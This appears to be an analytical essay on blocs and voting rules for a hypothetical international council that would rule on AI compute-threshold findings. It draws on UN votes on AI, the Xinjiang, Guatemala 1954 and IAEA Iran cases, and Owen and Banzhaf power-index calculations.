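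Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, a reason unrelated to the American one. Britain and China both spoke in support of the panel, though Britain wanted it to publish its working procedures and China wanted it to focus on helping poorer countries build capacity. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and fifteen other states, including Israel.

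Lopsided votes like this were common in that session, so the result is less informative about AI than it may seem. A table from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026), shows that even a resolution on International Coffee Day drew a no vote (150–1–1).

### When rivals vote together

A very different group of states opposed the resolution on nuclear command. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted no, as did Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

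Six of these nine states have nuclear weapons, so a shared interest in their own arsenals explains the group better than any alliance does. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, adds that some of the allies that nuclear powers protect also opposed the text or abstained. Russia and the United States also voted no on military AI, while Britain and France neither voted no nor abstained. Britain and France joined Russia and the United States when the vote concerned their own nuclear weapons.

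This matters for threshold findings because a lower compute cap would also bind the states that own the technology. A list of blocs based on general friendship would put the United States and Russia on opposite sides, so it would have missed the strongest opposition here. The United States and China have not both opposed a limit on AI in any equivalent vote. On autonomous weapons, China abstained and Russia voted no in both 2023 and 2025. Under a fixed quota, those would count as two refusals each time, but the United States voted yes in 2023.

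### China, Russia and the Western group

China and Russia do not always vote together on AI either. In November 2025, China voted for the military AI resolution and Russia voted against it. In 2023, Russia opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons can make fewer mistakes than human operators, that existing international law covers them, and that the Geneva expert group is the right forum. It also rejected any binding treaty or moratorium.

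China's stated position is more favourable to international rules. At the UN it is part of the Group of 77 and China, which asks for AI governance that includes developing countries and gives them access to the technology. When Kratsios rejected centralised control at the Security Council in September 2026, the Chinese side called for limits and close cooperation on safety (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the opposing view would help certain major powers keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

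It isn't clear how far that position would carry over to a vote on thresholds. China has supported texts on access and capacity, which require little of it. None of these votes involved anything like a finding that would stop a Chinese training run, which would be harder for China to support.

Russia and China did vote together on Russia's own resolution, the only AI resolution in the table that many states opposed. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. It leaves out military uses and supports the scientific panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It also calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI, as Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*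 reports. Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar also voted yes.

Chumakov, who is not a neutral source, says Western governments wanted to delay decisions. The text's support for the panel would help explain a no vote from the United States, which had voted against the panel's appointment nine months earlier. It is a less likely reason for Britain and the European Union, which had both spoken in favour of the panel. They may have objected to the language on sharing technology, which CNews reports as the sticking point, or to the sponsors.

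The Western group seems to have been about its usual size, while Russia had unusually little support. In December 2025, a resolution against being the first to place weapons in outer space, which promotes a draft treaty by China and Russia, passed by 123 votes to 52, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly's yearly text on a "democratic and equitable international order" passed by 119 to 55, with 7 abstentions. The AI resolution drew about the same number of no votes (57), but some 40 fewer yes votes and far more abstentions. Without the names of the states that voted each way, this is only a comparison of totals, but it suggests that a good part of the usual majority on such texts would not automatically back a Russian and Chinese position on AI.

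### Majorities, two thirds and abstentions

Whether a resolution passes depends on the threshold and on the total against which yes votes are measured. The Assembly's rules count only members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. The draft ISIA treaty uses the same phrase. Under a fixed quota of yes votes, abstentions have the same effect as no votes.

| Vote | Yes as a share of yes and no votes | Of all votes, with abstentions | Of all 193 members |
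|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, Dec 2025 | 97.1% | 94.4% | 86.5% |
| Autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | 96.5% | 92.7% | 85.0% |
| AI in nuclear command | 92.9% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| Scientific panel | 98.3% | 96.7% | 60.6% |
| Russia's AI resolution | 58.1% | 44.4% | 40.9% |

Russia's resolution received 79 yes votes and 57 no votes, with 42 abstentions. That is a majority of the yes and no votes, but a two-thirds rule would require 91 of the 136, so the resolution would fall 12 votes short. To reach two thirds, Russia would have to persuade 12 states to switch from no to yes, or 35 of the 42 abstainers to vote yes, since each abstainer who votes also raises the total (114 of 171). If abstentions counted as refusals, the resolution would also lack a simple majority, which would be 90 of 178 votes.

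The panel passes easily under either rule when only yes and no votes count. But 72 members did not vote, and if absences counted as no votes, the panel too would fall 12 votes short of the 129 needed for two thirds of the full membership. The nuclear command resolution would pass a two-thirds rule with abstentions included in the total, but by only four votes.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the expert group that Russia and the United States prefer, decide by consensus, the strictest threshold, so any one of them can block a proposal. At talks in Geneva this month, nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 that may or may not be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer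 Robots'* (2026). A two-thirds rule would have required 86 votes, which the supporters apparently had. Eleven months earlier, the same three states were among the six that lost a 164–6 vote on the same subject in the Assembly.

### A replay on fifteen states

An analyst can estimate what these votes would mean on a smaller council by looking up how each of the fifteen states on the Security Council in 2026 voted. Besides the five permanent members, they are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. The Security Council, without its vetoes, is only a stand-in for the fifteen-member council, but it has the same number of seats and a similar regional spread.

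In the committee roll call on the 2025 military AI resolution, thirteen of the fifteen states voted yes, and Russia and the United States voted no. That is enough to pass at a quota of 8 or 10. To block the resolution at 10, the two opponents would have needed four more states to refuse. The seven operative paragraphs each received between 12 and 14 yes votes from these states, so they would also pass at either quota.

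The UN has also published committee roll calls for the 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, so an analyst could count those votes in the same way. The table instead uses the later Assembly votes on those resolutions. Its figures for these and the remaining votes come from meeting summaries and press reports. They count every state as present and voting yes unless a source names it as opposing or abstaining, which is the most favourable assumption for the resolution. Where the summaries and reports leave out many names, the table gives a maximum.

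| Vote | Refusals among the fifteen | Yes votes | Quota 8 | Quota 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Russia, China | 13 | passes | passes |
| Military AI, 2024 | Russia | 14 | passes | passes |
| Autonomous weapons, Dec 2025 | Russia, US, China | 12 | passes | passes |
| Military AI, 2025 | Russia, US | 13 | passes | passes |
| AI in nuclear command | Russia, US, Britain, France, perhaps others | at most 11 | uncertain | uncertain |
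| Scientific panel | US | 14 | passes | passes |
| Russia's AI resolution | probably US, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece, Latvia | at most 9 | uncertain | fails |

The panel's 14 yes votes depend heavily on attendance. If those 14 states had been absent at the same rate as the rest of the UN, about 5 would have missed the vote. The remaining 9 yes votes would meet a quota of 8 but not a quota of 10.

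The four permanent members that voted no on the nuclear command resolution need only two more refusals to block it at a quota of 10. Denmark, Greece and Latvia belong to NATO, which relies on American, British and French nuclear weapons. If all three abstained, the resolution would fail at a quota of 10. At a quota of 8, it would pass only if all eight remaining states voted yes, including China and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons.

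Russia's resolution can't get 10 yes votes if the six Western members all vote no. To get eight, it would need China, Russia and at least six of the other seven members: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Of the states worldwide that took part and did not vote no, 65% voted yes. At that rate, four or five of the seven would vote yes, for a total of six or seven with China and Russia.

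The most plausible blocking coalitions in these votes, on a council of this kind, are a Western group opposing a Russian text and a group of nuclear powers with a few allies. The United States falls far short of a blocking coalition, whether alone or with the states that joined it on military AI. Five elected members leave the Security Council at the end of 2026, and their replacements could change the uncertain results because the margin is only two or three refusals.

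### What leaves no trace

The General Assembly records states' positions on a text only if a state requests a vote. Otherwise, it adopts the text by consensus. In 2025, Iran, Russia and the United States requested the votes on autonomous weapons, and the same three states and Israel requested those on military AI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

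Three of the most important AI resolutions passed without a vote. In March 2024 the United States led the UN's first resolution on AI, which 123 countries co-sponsored, including China, according to the Morning Star. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports. An analyst who looked only at roll calls would see the United States and China on different sides and miss that each had let the other's resolution through.

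Consensus can also hide opposition. On the day in August when the Assembly created the panel, the United States forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote no (114–1–19), but it did not ask for a vote on the panel. In February it objected strongly to the panel and lost the vote 117–2–2. Counting its silence in August as support would have led to a wrong prediction of its vote in February.

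The larger difference between these votes and those of a threshold council is their subject matter. States decided whether to hold talks, endorse principles or appoint experts. They never had to accept or reject a measurement, such as whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel comes closest, because its members will assess evidence, but states voted only on who those members should be.

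## When allied votes decided a contested finding

States have voted on disputed facts in bodies where the accused state or its allies also had a vote, though they have not yet voted on whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council refused to debate a report on abuses in Xinjiang, a region of western China. In June 1954 the Security Council refused to take up Guatemala's complaint that its neighbours were helping an invasion. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the rules that let inspectors account for nuclear material.

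Only the Iran vote was on a finding itself. The other two decided whether states would debate an accusation. Blocking is easier at that stage, because a government can vote against a debate without claiming that the evidence is wrong.

| | Xinjiang, 2022 | Guatemala, 1954 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 47 | 11 | 35 |
| Yes–no–abstain | 17–19–11 | 4–5–2 | 19–3–11 |
| Rule | majority of yes and no votes | seven yes votes, no veto | majority of yes and no votes |
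| Leading opponent | China | United States | Russia and China |
| Its share of the votes | 2.1% | 9.1% | 5.7% together |
| Needed to block | 17 no votes | 5 refusals | 19 no votes |
| Found | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Needed under a two-thirds rule | 9 no votes | 4 refusals | 10 no votes |
| Result under a two-thirds rule | still fails | still fails | still passes |

In the Xinjiang and Iran votes, opponents could block the proposal by matching or exceeding the number of yes votes. Guatemala's case required a fixed number of yes votes, so an abstention had the same effect as a no vote.

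### Xinjiang

The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022 and concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity in its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The United States and its partners then proposed a debate at the Council's next session. Their two-clause text, printed in The Geneva Observer (2022), took note of the assessment "with interest" and scheduled the debate, so states could vote for it without endorsing the assessment.

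China had one of the 47 votes and needed at least 16 other states to match the 17 supporters. Eighteen voted with it, and GMA News' *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* (2022) names them all. Eight were African (Cameroon, Eritrea, Gabon, Ivory Coast, Mauritania, Namibia, Senegal and Sudan), seven were Asian (Pakistan, Indonesia, Nepal, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), and the other three were Venezuela, Cuba and Bolivia. Twelve of the 18 belong to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, although the report was about the treatment of Muslims. The 17 supporters, whom Human Rights Voices lists, were mostly European states and American allies, plus a few others such as Honduras, Paraguay and Somalia.

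China's side won by two votes, 19 to 17. The debate would have gone ahead if three of China's supporters had abstained, if two had changed sides, or if three of the 11 abstaining states had voted yes. Ukraine, one of the 11, asked the next day to be registered as supporting the debate and gave no explanation, according to CIVICUS Lens' *China*. That would have made the vote 19 to 18, as Human Rights Watch (2022) noted.

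A two-thirds rule would have made China's task much easier. The sponsors would have needed 24 of the 36 yes and no votes, seven more than they had, and China would still have won if ten of its 18 partners had abstained.

This was only the second motion the Council had rejected in its 16 years, according to The New Arab (2022). Such defeats may be rare partly because sponsors count votes beforehand and drop proposals they expect to lose. If so, roll calls understate how often a bloc stops a proposal.

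### Guatemala

In June 1954, rebels armed and trained by the CIA entered Guatemala from Honduras. Guatemala asked the Security Council to act against Honduras and Nicaragua for helping the rebels. The United States argued that the dispute belonged with the Organization of American States (OAS), and on 25 June the Council voted on whether to put the complaint on its agenda.

This was a procedural vote, so no permanent member had a veto. The Charter, as reproduced in the United Nations' study of Council practice, required seven yes votes out of eleven. Any five members could block by not voting yes, and the United States had one of the eleven votes.

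Brazil, Colombia, Nationalist China and Turkey voted no with the United States, while Britain and France abstained. The Soviet Union, Lebanon, Denmark and New Zealand voted yes, according to a press report from the time, Papers Past's *No U.N. Action on Guatemala*. Three days later, a British minister gave Parliament the same tally of five against and four in favour (Hansard (1954)). A footnote in the Office of the Historian's collection of American diplomatic papers reverses the tally, apparently by mistake, but the complaint would also have failed with five votes in favour and four against.

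Before the vote, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to France, which on 20 June had carried a resolution, despite American objections, calling for an end to the bloodshed. He said the matter was "of no direct interest to them and of vital concern to us", according to the Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, and reminded the French that the United States had supported them over Tunisia and Morocco.

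The day before the vote, Dulles telephoned Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, with a message from President Eisenhower. Lodge was to tell Britain and France that if they backed Guatemala, the United States would feel free to ignore their wishes on Egypt, Cyprus and other colonial problems. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation, by the Secretary of State* records that the President did not want it to sound like a threat, but Dulles called it a "two-way street".

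The two abstentions did not decide the result, because even if Britain and France had both voted yes, the complaint would have had only six of the seven votes it needed. Under a simple majority, those two votes would have carried it by six to five. The seven-vote quota meant that the United States could win with four partners and did not need to persuade its two most powerful allies.

Seven of the other ten members had a defence treaty with the United States. Of these seven, Brazil, Colombia and Turkey voted no, Britain and France abstained, and Denmark and New Zealand voted yes. On this one vote, the follow rate (the probability that an ally copies the leading state's vote) is three in seven, or five in seven if an abstention counts as following.

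France had gained from the same rule two years earlier. In April 1952, eleven Asian and African states asked the Council to discuss Tunisia, then under French control. Five members voted yes, two voted no and four abstained, according to the United Nations' record of the case, so the item fell two votes short of the seven it needed.

### Iran

The IAEA's inspectors had spent years asking Iran to explain traces of uranium at sites it had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board decided that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate amounted to non-compliance, according to the text quoted in a Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The board meets behind closed doors, so the public tallies come from diplomats who were there, but the UN Geneva (2025) account gives the same figures.

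The finding would have passed by 19 to 14 even if Russia and China had persuaded all 11 abstaining members to vote no. Under a two-thirds rule, it would still have passed on the actual vote, with 19 of the 22 yes and no votes (86%), but Russia and China could have blocked it by persuading seven of the abstainers to vote no.

The board has voted on Iran several times since 2024. The right-hand column below scales the yes votes to a fifteen-member council, where anything other than a yes vote counts as a no.

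| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Voting no | Yes votes per 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, censure | 20–2–12 | Russia, China | 8.6 |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso | 8.1 |
| June 2026, demand for a declaration of uranium stocks | 21–3–10 | Russia, China, Niger | 9.0 |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | Russia, China, Niger | 9.9 |

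The 2024 figures come from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the June 2026 figures from Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026), and the September figures from Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

At most one other state joined Russia and China in voting against each resolution, and all four resolutions passed by a wide margin under the board's own rule. But all four would have failed if the rule had required yes votes from two thirds of all members (24 of 35), the September one by a single vote. Nearly all the blocking would have come from abstentions, and nothing in the tallies suggests that most of the abstaining states belong to a Russian or Chinese bloc.

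The rise from 19 to 23 yes votes may not reflect a trend, because the elected seats rotate and each resolution asked for something different. The June and September 2026 votes are easier to compare, because the board's seats change only at the agency's annual conference later in September. Between those two votes, yes votes rose by two and abstentions fell by two, even though the September resolution took the harsher step of reporting Iran to the Security Council.

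The majority also followed alliance lines. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 states that voted yes in June 2025. They were the United States, 12 of its allies in NATO or the Pacific, and Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Georgia, Morocco and Ukraine. The roll call doesn't show whether the allies voted yes out of loyalty or because they believed the inspectors.

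### Interest, pressure or doubt

A state can vote with a leading power because it wants the same result, because the leading power pressured it, or because it doubts the evidence. The reason matters for forecasting its next vote. A state that wants the same result will probably vote the same way again without persuasion, while one under pressure may defect when the pressure stops, and one that doubts the evidence may change its vote if inspectors produce stronger evidence.

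Shared interest probably explains a good part of the Xinjiang vote. An Asian diplomat told The Geneva Observer that a debate would make China "the new Israel", whose conduct the Council discusses at every session. Governments that expect criticism of their own record have reason to prevent that kind of scrutiny, whatever they think of China. Venezuela and Eritrea, which both voted no, were already under investigation by Council-appointed experts. China's ambassador appealed to the same worry just before the vote by warning of a "dangerous shortcut", The New Arab reported.

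Indonesia's vote is the best evidence that a country can vote no without disbelieving the finding. Its delegation voiced deep concern about the treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang, then voted against discussing it.

Both sides also applied pressure. DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) attributes the result to Chinese lobbying, while GMA News describes Western governments scrambling for votes. But reports of lobbying can't establish whose vote it changed, and offers of aid are even harder to trace from a roll call.

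The Guatemala papers are more useful because they record what Washington told its allies and when. France got its own resolution passed on 20 June, received Dulles's complaint, and abstained five days later. That sequence fits American pressure fairly well, though the French may have had other reasons. Britain publicly cited doubt about the facts. Selwyn Lloyd, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the Council had to establish what had happened before it could act, and that observers from an inter-American committee could do that fastest (Hansard).

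New Zealand agreed with Britain on how to settle the facts but voted differently, which suggests that uncertainty alone can't explain the British abstention. New Zealand's delegate said he shared Britain's confidence in the committee, and he also wanted the Council to wait for the committee's report. But he voted to put the complaint on the agenda and then adjourn, because he thought the Council should not appear to give up its responsibilities. In a later debate Richard Crossman, a Labour MP, alleged that Britain had "climbed down" because the United States threatened a veto. According to Hansard, Lloyd answered only that the Soviet Union had cast the sole veto.

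If doubt drove votes on Iran, those votes should have changed as the evidence did. The small shift between June and September 2026 is at least consistent with that. On 1 September, the IAEA reported that Iran was still refusing to engage with it and that the agency could not verify the nuclear material at several sites. Eight days later, two states that had abstained in June no longer did. But two votes are very little evidence, and those states may have had other reasons to change, including the war between the United States and Iran that had begun in February.

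Russia and China did not change their position. Together with Iran, they argued in September that the board's decision lacked a legal basis and "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In June they had called the agency's reports political, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. These objections are mostly about who makes the finding and why, so better measurements would be unlikely to answer them.

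This evidence suggests that states tend to vote on technical findings along alliance lines, but mainly when they are closely aligned with one side. Many of the states in between abstain. A vote tests loyalty better when the bloc's leading state itself has something to hide. Guatemala is the only one of these cases in which American allies faced such a vote, and they split three ways.

### When the accused developer is based in the leading state

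In the Iran votes, Russia and China were defending a partner. If the suspect AI model belonged to a company in California or Hangzhou, the United States or China would be defending its own industry. That would be more like the votes on Xinjiang, where China was the accused, and Guatemala, where the United States had secretly organised the invasion. China and the United States each won their vote, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

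In 1954 the Charter already barred an accused state from voting on some decisions about disputes, though not on procedural ones. On the fifteen-member council, such a bar would not change the number of allies needed to block a finding. With fourteen states voting instead of fifteen, a simple majority is still eight and two thirds is still ten, so blocking still takes seven allies under the simple majority and five under two thirds. The bar would help only if it extended to close allies or came with a lower quota.

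The leading state probably gains more from controlling the evidence than from its own vote. Iran could keep inspectors out of its bombed facilities, and the United States or China could keep evaluators away from a model or a data centre. Allies could then say, as Britain did in 1954, that they were waiting for the facts. The IAEA board dealt with this problem by treating Iran's failure to cooperate as the breach, so it did not have to prove that Iran was building a weapon. An AI treaty could similarly count a refusal to allow testing as grounds for a finding.

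A treaty could also put every report from its technical staff on the council's agenda automatically. That would have removed the votes that China won in 2022 and the United States won in 1954, though their allies could still have voted against any next step. States sometimes go further and let inspectors make the finding. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons authorised its staff to identify who was behind chemical attacks, despite Russia's opposition.

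Governments should be less afraid of being the next target of a finding on AI than of one on human rights. Every government has a human rights record to defend, but few have a company that could train a model near the threshold. Venezuela or Eritrea would therefore have little to fear for themselves when deciding whether to protect an American or a Chinese developer. The leading state would have to rely more on pressure, or on states that depend on its technology, and Guatemala's case suggests that even treaty allies do not always yield to pressure.

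A finding that wins the vote may still have little effect if another body has to act on it. The IAEA board has reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but Russia and China have vetoes there. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the referral "an exercise in futility". The draft ISIA treaty has no veto in its Executive Council. If an AI agreement left enforcement to the Security Council instead, the United States or China could let a finding against its own developer pass and then veto enforcement, without needing allies.

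## Treating each bloc as one player: the Owen value

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each state on a council of fifteen equal members 1/15 of the power, whether it votes alone or always with four allies. In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen adapted the index to voters who belong to blocs. His version, the Owen value, also takes as input a partition of the voters, which is a list of blocs in which every voter appears exactly once. A state without allies counts as a bloc of one. Game theorists call the voters, the voting rule and the partition together a game with prior unions (or "a priori unions").

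Suppose the United States and four allies form one bloc, China and two allies form another, and the other seven council members are independents. I chose this 5–3–7 split for convenience, and it is generous to the United States, given how few states followed it on military AI in 2025.

Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had already studied games with blocs in 1974. In their version, according to Giménez and Puente's *The Owen and the Owen–Banzhaf Values*, each bloc plays a separate game. That would be useless for this council, because neither bloc can reach a quota of 8 or 10 by itself, so every state would have zero power. Owen's version allows blocs to combine with each other.

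### Two rounds of random arrival

Owen's construction works as follows:

1. The blocs join the yes camp one at a time, in random order. All members of a bloc enter before the next bloc starts.
2. The bloc that brings the number of yes votes up to the quota is the pivotal bloc.
3. The members of the pivotal bloc enter in random order, and the state that casts the deciding vote is the pivot.

A state's Owen value is the share of all such orders in which it is the pivot. For example, suppose the quota is 10 and China's bloc and three independents arrive before the US bloc. They bring six votes, so the fourth member of the US bloc to arrive casts the tenth vote and is the pivot. Each of the US bloc's five members is equally likely to be fourth.

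Another way to get the same number is to start from the Shapley–Shubik index and discard every order in which an outsider stands between two members of the same bloc. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, gives the number of remaining orders as the factorial of the number of blocs multiplied by the factorial of each bloc's size. The council has nine blocs, counting each independent as a bloc of one, so 9! × 5! × 3! = 261,273,600 orders remain, or one in 5,005 of the 15! orders used in the original index.

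There is no need to list every ordering of the blocs. At quota 10, the US bloc is pivotal if the blocs ahead of it together have between five and nine votes. The US bloc is equally likely to arrive in any of the nine places, and its chance of being pivotal is easy to work out for each place.

| Place of the US bloc | When it is pivotal | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, 2nd or 3rd | never (at most 4 votes ahead) | 0 |
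| 4th | if China's bloc is among the 3 ahead | 3/8 |
| 5th | if China's bloc is among the 4 ahead | 4/8 |
| 6th, 7th or 8th | always (5 to 9 votes ahead) | 1 each |
| 9th | never (already 10 votes ahead) | 0 |

The chances add up to 31/8. Dividing by the nine places gives 31/72, or 43%.

China's bloc is pivotal when seven to nine votes come before it. This happens when it is in fourth, fifth or sixth place and the US bloc is ahead of it (probabilities 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8), or when it is in eighth place and the US bloc is behind it (1/8). These probabilities add up to 13/8, and each of the nine places is equally likely, so its share is 13/72. The seven independents split the remaining 28/72 equally, getting 1/18 each.

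The same count gives the shares for a quota of 8 and for a 6–3–6 council where one independent has joined the US bloc.

| Share of power | 5–3–7, quota 10 | 5–3–7, quota 8 | 6–3–6, quota 10 | 6–3–6, quota 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bloc | 31/72 (43.1%) | 5/12 (41.7%) | 33/56 (58.9%) | 15/28 (53.6%) |
| China's bloc | 13/72 (18.1%) | 1/6 (16.7%) | 9/56 (16.1%) | 3/28 (10.7%) |
| Each independent | 1/18 (5.6%) | 5/84 (6.0%) | 1/24 (4.2%) | 5/84 (6.0%) |

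On the 5–3–7 council at quota 10, the larger bloc has 33% of the votes and 43% of the power, while the smaller has 20% of the votes and 18% of the power. Lowering the quota to 8 shifts a little power from both blocs to the independents.

### A fifth ally

On the 6–3–6 council, the US bloc has a veto at quota 10 because only nine states remain outside it. The bloc is therefore always pivotal when it arrives last, whereas a five-member bloc never would be, since the other ten states would already have adopted the finding. The sixth member raises the bloc's share from 43% to 59% and reduces each remaining independent's power by a quarter.

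The six-member bloc can block any finding alone but needs four more votes to adopt one. Its share is only 59% because the Owen value, like the Shapley–Shubik index, measures the power to pass a finding and the power to block one together. Counting refusals instead of supporting votes would not change any share. A finding fails at the sixth refusal, and the state that casts it would cast the deciding vote for adoption if the order were reversed.

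To measure blocking alone, it makes sense to also calculate Coleman's power to prevent action, with each bloc as a single voter. The nine blocs of the 5–3–7 council can divide in 512 ways. At quota 10, the finding passes in 150 of these divisions, and the US bloc could have stopped it in 148 (99%). The two exceptions are when all ten other states vote yes. China's bloc could have stopped it in 92 (61%). On the 6–3–6 council, the finding passes in 85 of 256 divisions, and the US bloc could have stopped it in all of them.

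By Coleman's measure, then, the fifth ally adds almost nothing. That is misleading too, because the measure assumes each bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no. Under that assumption, the other eight blocs all vote yes only once in 256 times. In real votes on AI, near-unanimity is common. For example, thirteen of the fifteen states on the 2026 Security Council voted for the military AI resolution. When everyone outside the US bloc supports a finding, five refusals are not enough to block it, but six are.

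### The formula and its Banzhaf version

The formula for the Owen value multiplies two Shapley–Shubik weights, one for the blocs and one for the members of the state's own bloc.

Owen value of state i = Σ [r!(m − r − 1)! ÷ m!] × [t!(p − t − 1)! ÷ p!]

Here m is the number of blocs and p is the number of states in i's own bloc. The sum runs over every combination of r other blocs and t fellow members that loses without i and wins with i.

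The earlier example, with China's bloc and three independents ahead, can serve as a check. For a member of the US bloc, r is 4 and t is 3, so each combination has weight (4! × 4!/9!) × (3! × 1!/5!) = 1/630 × 1/20 = 1/12,600. There are 35 ways to choose the three independents and 4 ways to choose the three fellow members, so the 140 combinations total 1/90. Random arrival gives the same result. The US bloc is fifth one time in nine, China's bloc is ahead of it in half of those cases, and a given member is fourth in its bloc one time in five. Adding in all the other cases gives each member 31/360, a fifth of the bloc's 31/72.

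In 1982 Owen did the same for the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The resulting Banzhaf–Owen value uses the same combinations but weights them all equally.

Banzhaf–Owen value of state i = Σ [1 ÷ 2ᵐ⁻¹] × [1 ÷ 2ᵖ⁻¹]

The Owen value assumes that all orders of arrival are equally likely, first between the blocs and then within them. The Banzhaf–Owen value assumes that each of the other blocs votes as a unit and each fellow member of i's own bloc votes individually, all independently and with equal chances of yes or no. Both formulas therefore treat the other blocs as always voting together, but count cases in which i's own bloc is divided. Under the Owen value, these cases help determine how the members share what the bloc has won. Giménez and Puente describe this as bargaining, in which each subgroup claims what it could obtain from the other blocs if the rest of its own bloc left.

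A hybrid, the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, uses coin tosses between blocs and random orders within them. On the 5–3–7 council at quota 10, the three produce rather different pictures:

| Value for each state | Owen | Banzhaf–Owen | Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the US bloc | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.116 |
| Member of China's bloc | 0.060 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| Independent | 0.056 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

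A member of the US bloc has 43% more power than a member of China's bloc under the Owen value. The two are almost equal under the Banzhaf–Owen value, and the member of China's bloc has slightly more power under the hybrid. An analyst who reports that one bloc's members are more powerful should therefore say which index produced the result.

The Banzhaf–Owen values of a bloc's members also don't always add up to the bloc's power as a unit. The US bloc is critical in 148 of the 256 ways the other blocs can divide, a probability of 0.58, but its five members' values add up to 0.63. Giménez and Puente list three properties that the Owen value has and the Banzhaf–Owen value lacks: members' values add up to their bloc's value, all voters' values add up to 1, and interchangeable blocs get equal totals.

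Owen proved in 1977 that his value is the only one that meets five conditions. The voters' shares add up to the whole, a voter's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each, and a voter who never affects the result gets nothing. Interchangeable members of a bloc get equal shares, and so do interchangeable blocs. Mathematicians are still looking for other sets of conditions that lead to the same value. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) replaces the condition on interchangeable blocs with a weaker one on blocs that depend on each other, plus a requirement of consistency between games. These alternatives don't change the numbers, but they give people who dislike one of the conditions other grounds for accepting the value.

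### What the shares hide

Each country in a bloc has one vote on this council, so the Owen value splits the bloc's power equally among its members. At a quota of 10, the United States and its four allies each get 8.6%. If the United States decides how the bloc votes and the allies obey, it would be more accurate to assign 43% to the United States and nothing to its allies.

Other ways of dividing a bloc's power don't solve this. Nohn (2010), in *Essays on Bargaining and Voting Power*, compares several variants of another measure, the Public Good Index. One divides a bloc's power equally among its members. Others, which he developed with Manfred Holler, divide it according to how much power each member would have if it left, on the reasoning that a credible threat to leave gives a member influence over its partners. But if every member has one vote, they can all make the same threat, so they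 again get equal shares. No measure based only on the voting rule and the list of blocs can identify the leader, so doing that requires other evidence, such as the cables Dulles sent in 1954.

The Owen value also assumes that each bloc always votes together. If one of the six members votes yes, the veto is lost, and the 59% doesn't account for how likely that is.

A less obvious problem is that the Owen value groups allies together but doesn't keep opponents apart. In half of all orders, China's bloc joins the yes camp before the US bloc does. Of the 31/8 in the count above, 25/8 comes from these orders, so they account for about four fifths of the US bloc's power at quota 10. Similarly, twelve thirteenths of the power of China's bloc comes from orders in which the US bloc has already joined. Having China's bloc join first may be realistic for a finding that China supports and the United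 States is deciding whether to block. But if the two blocs always take opposite sides, many of the orders behind these shares could never occur.

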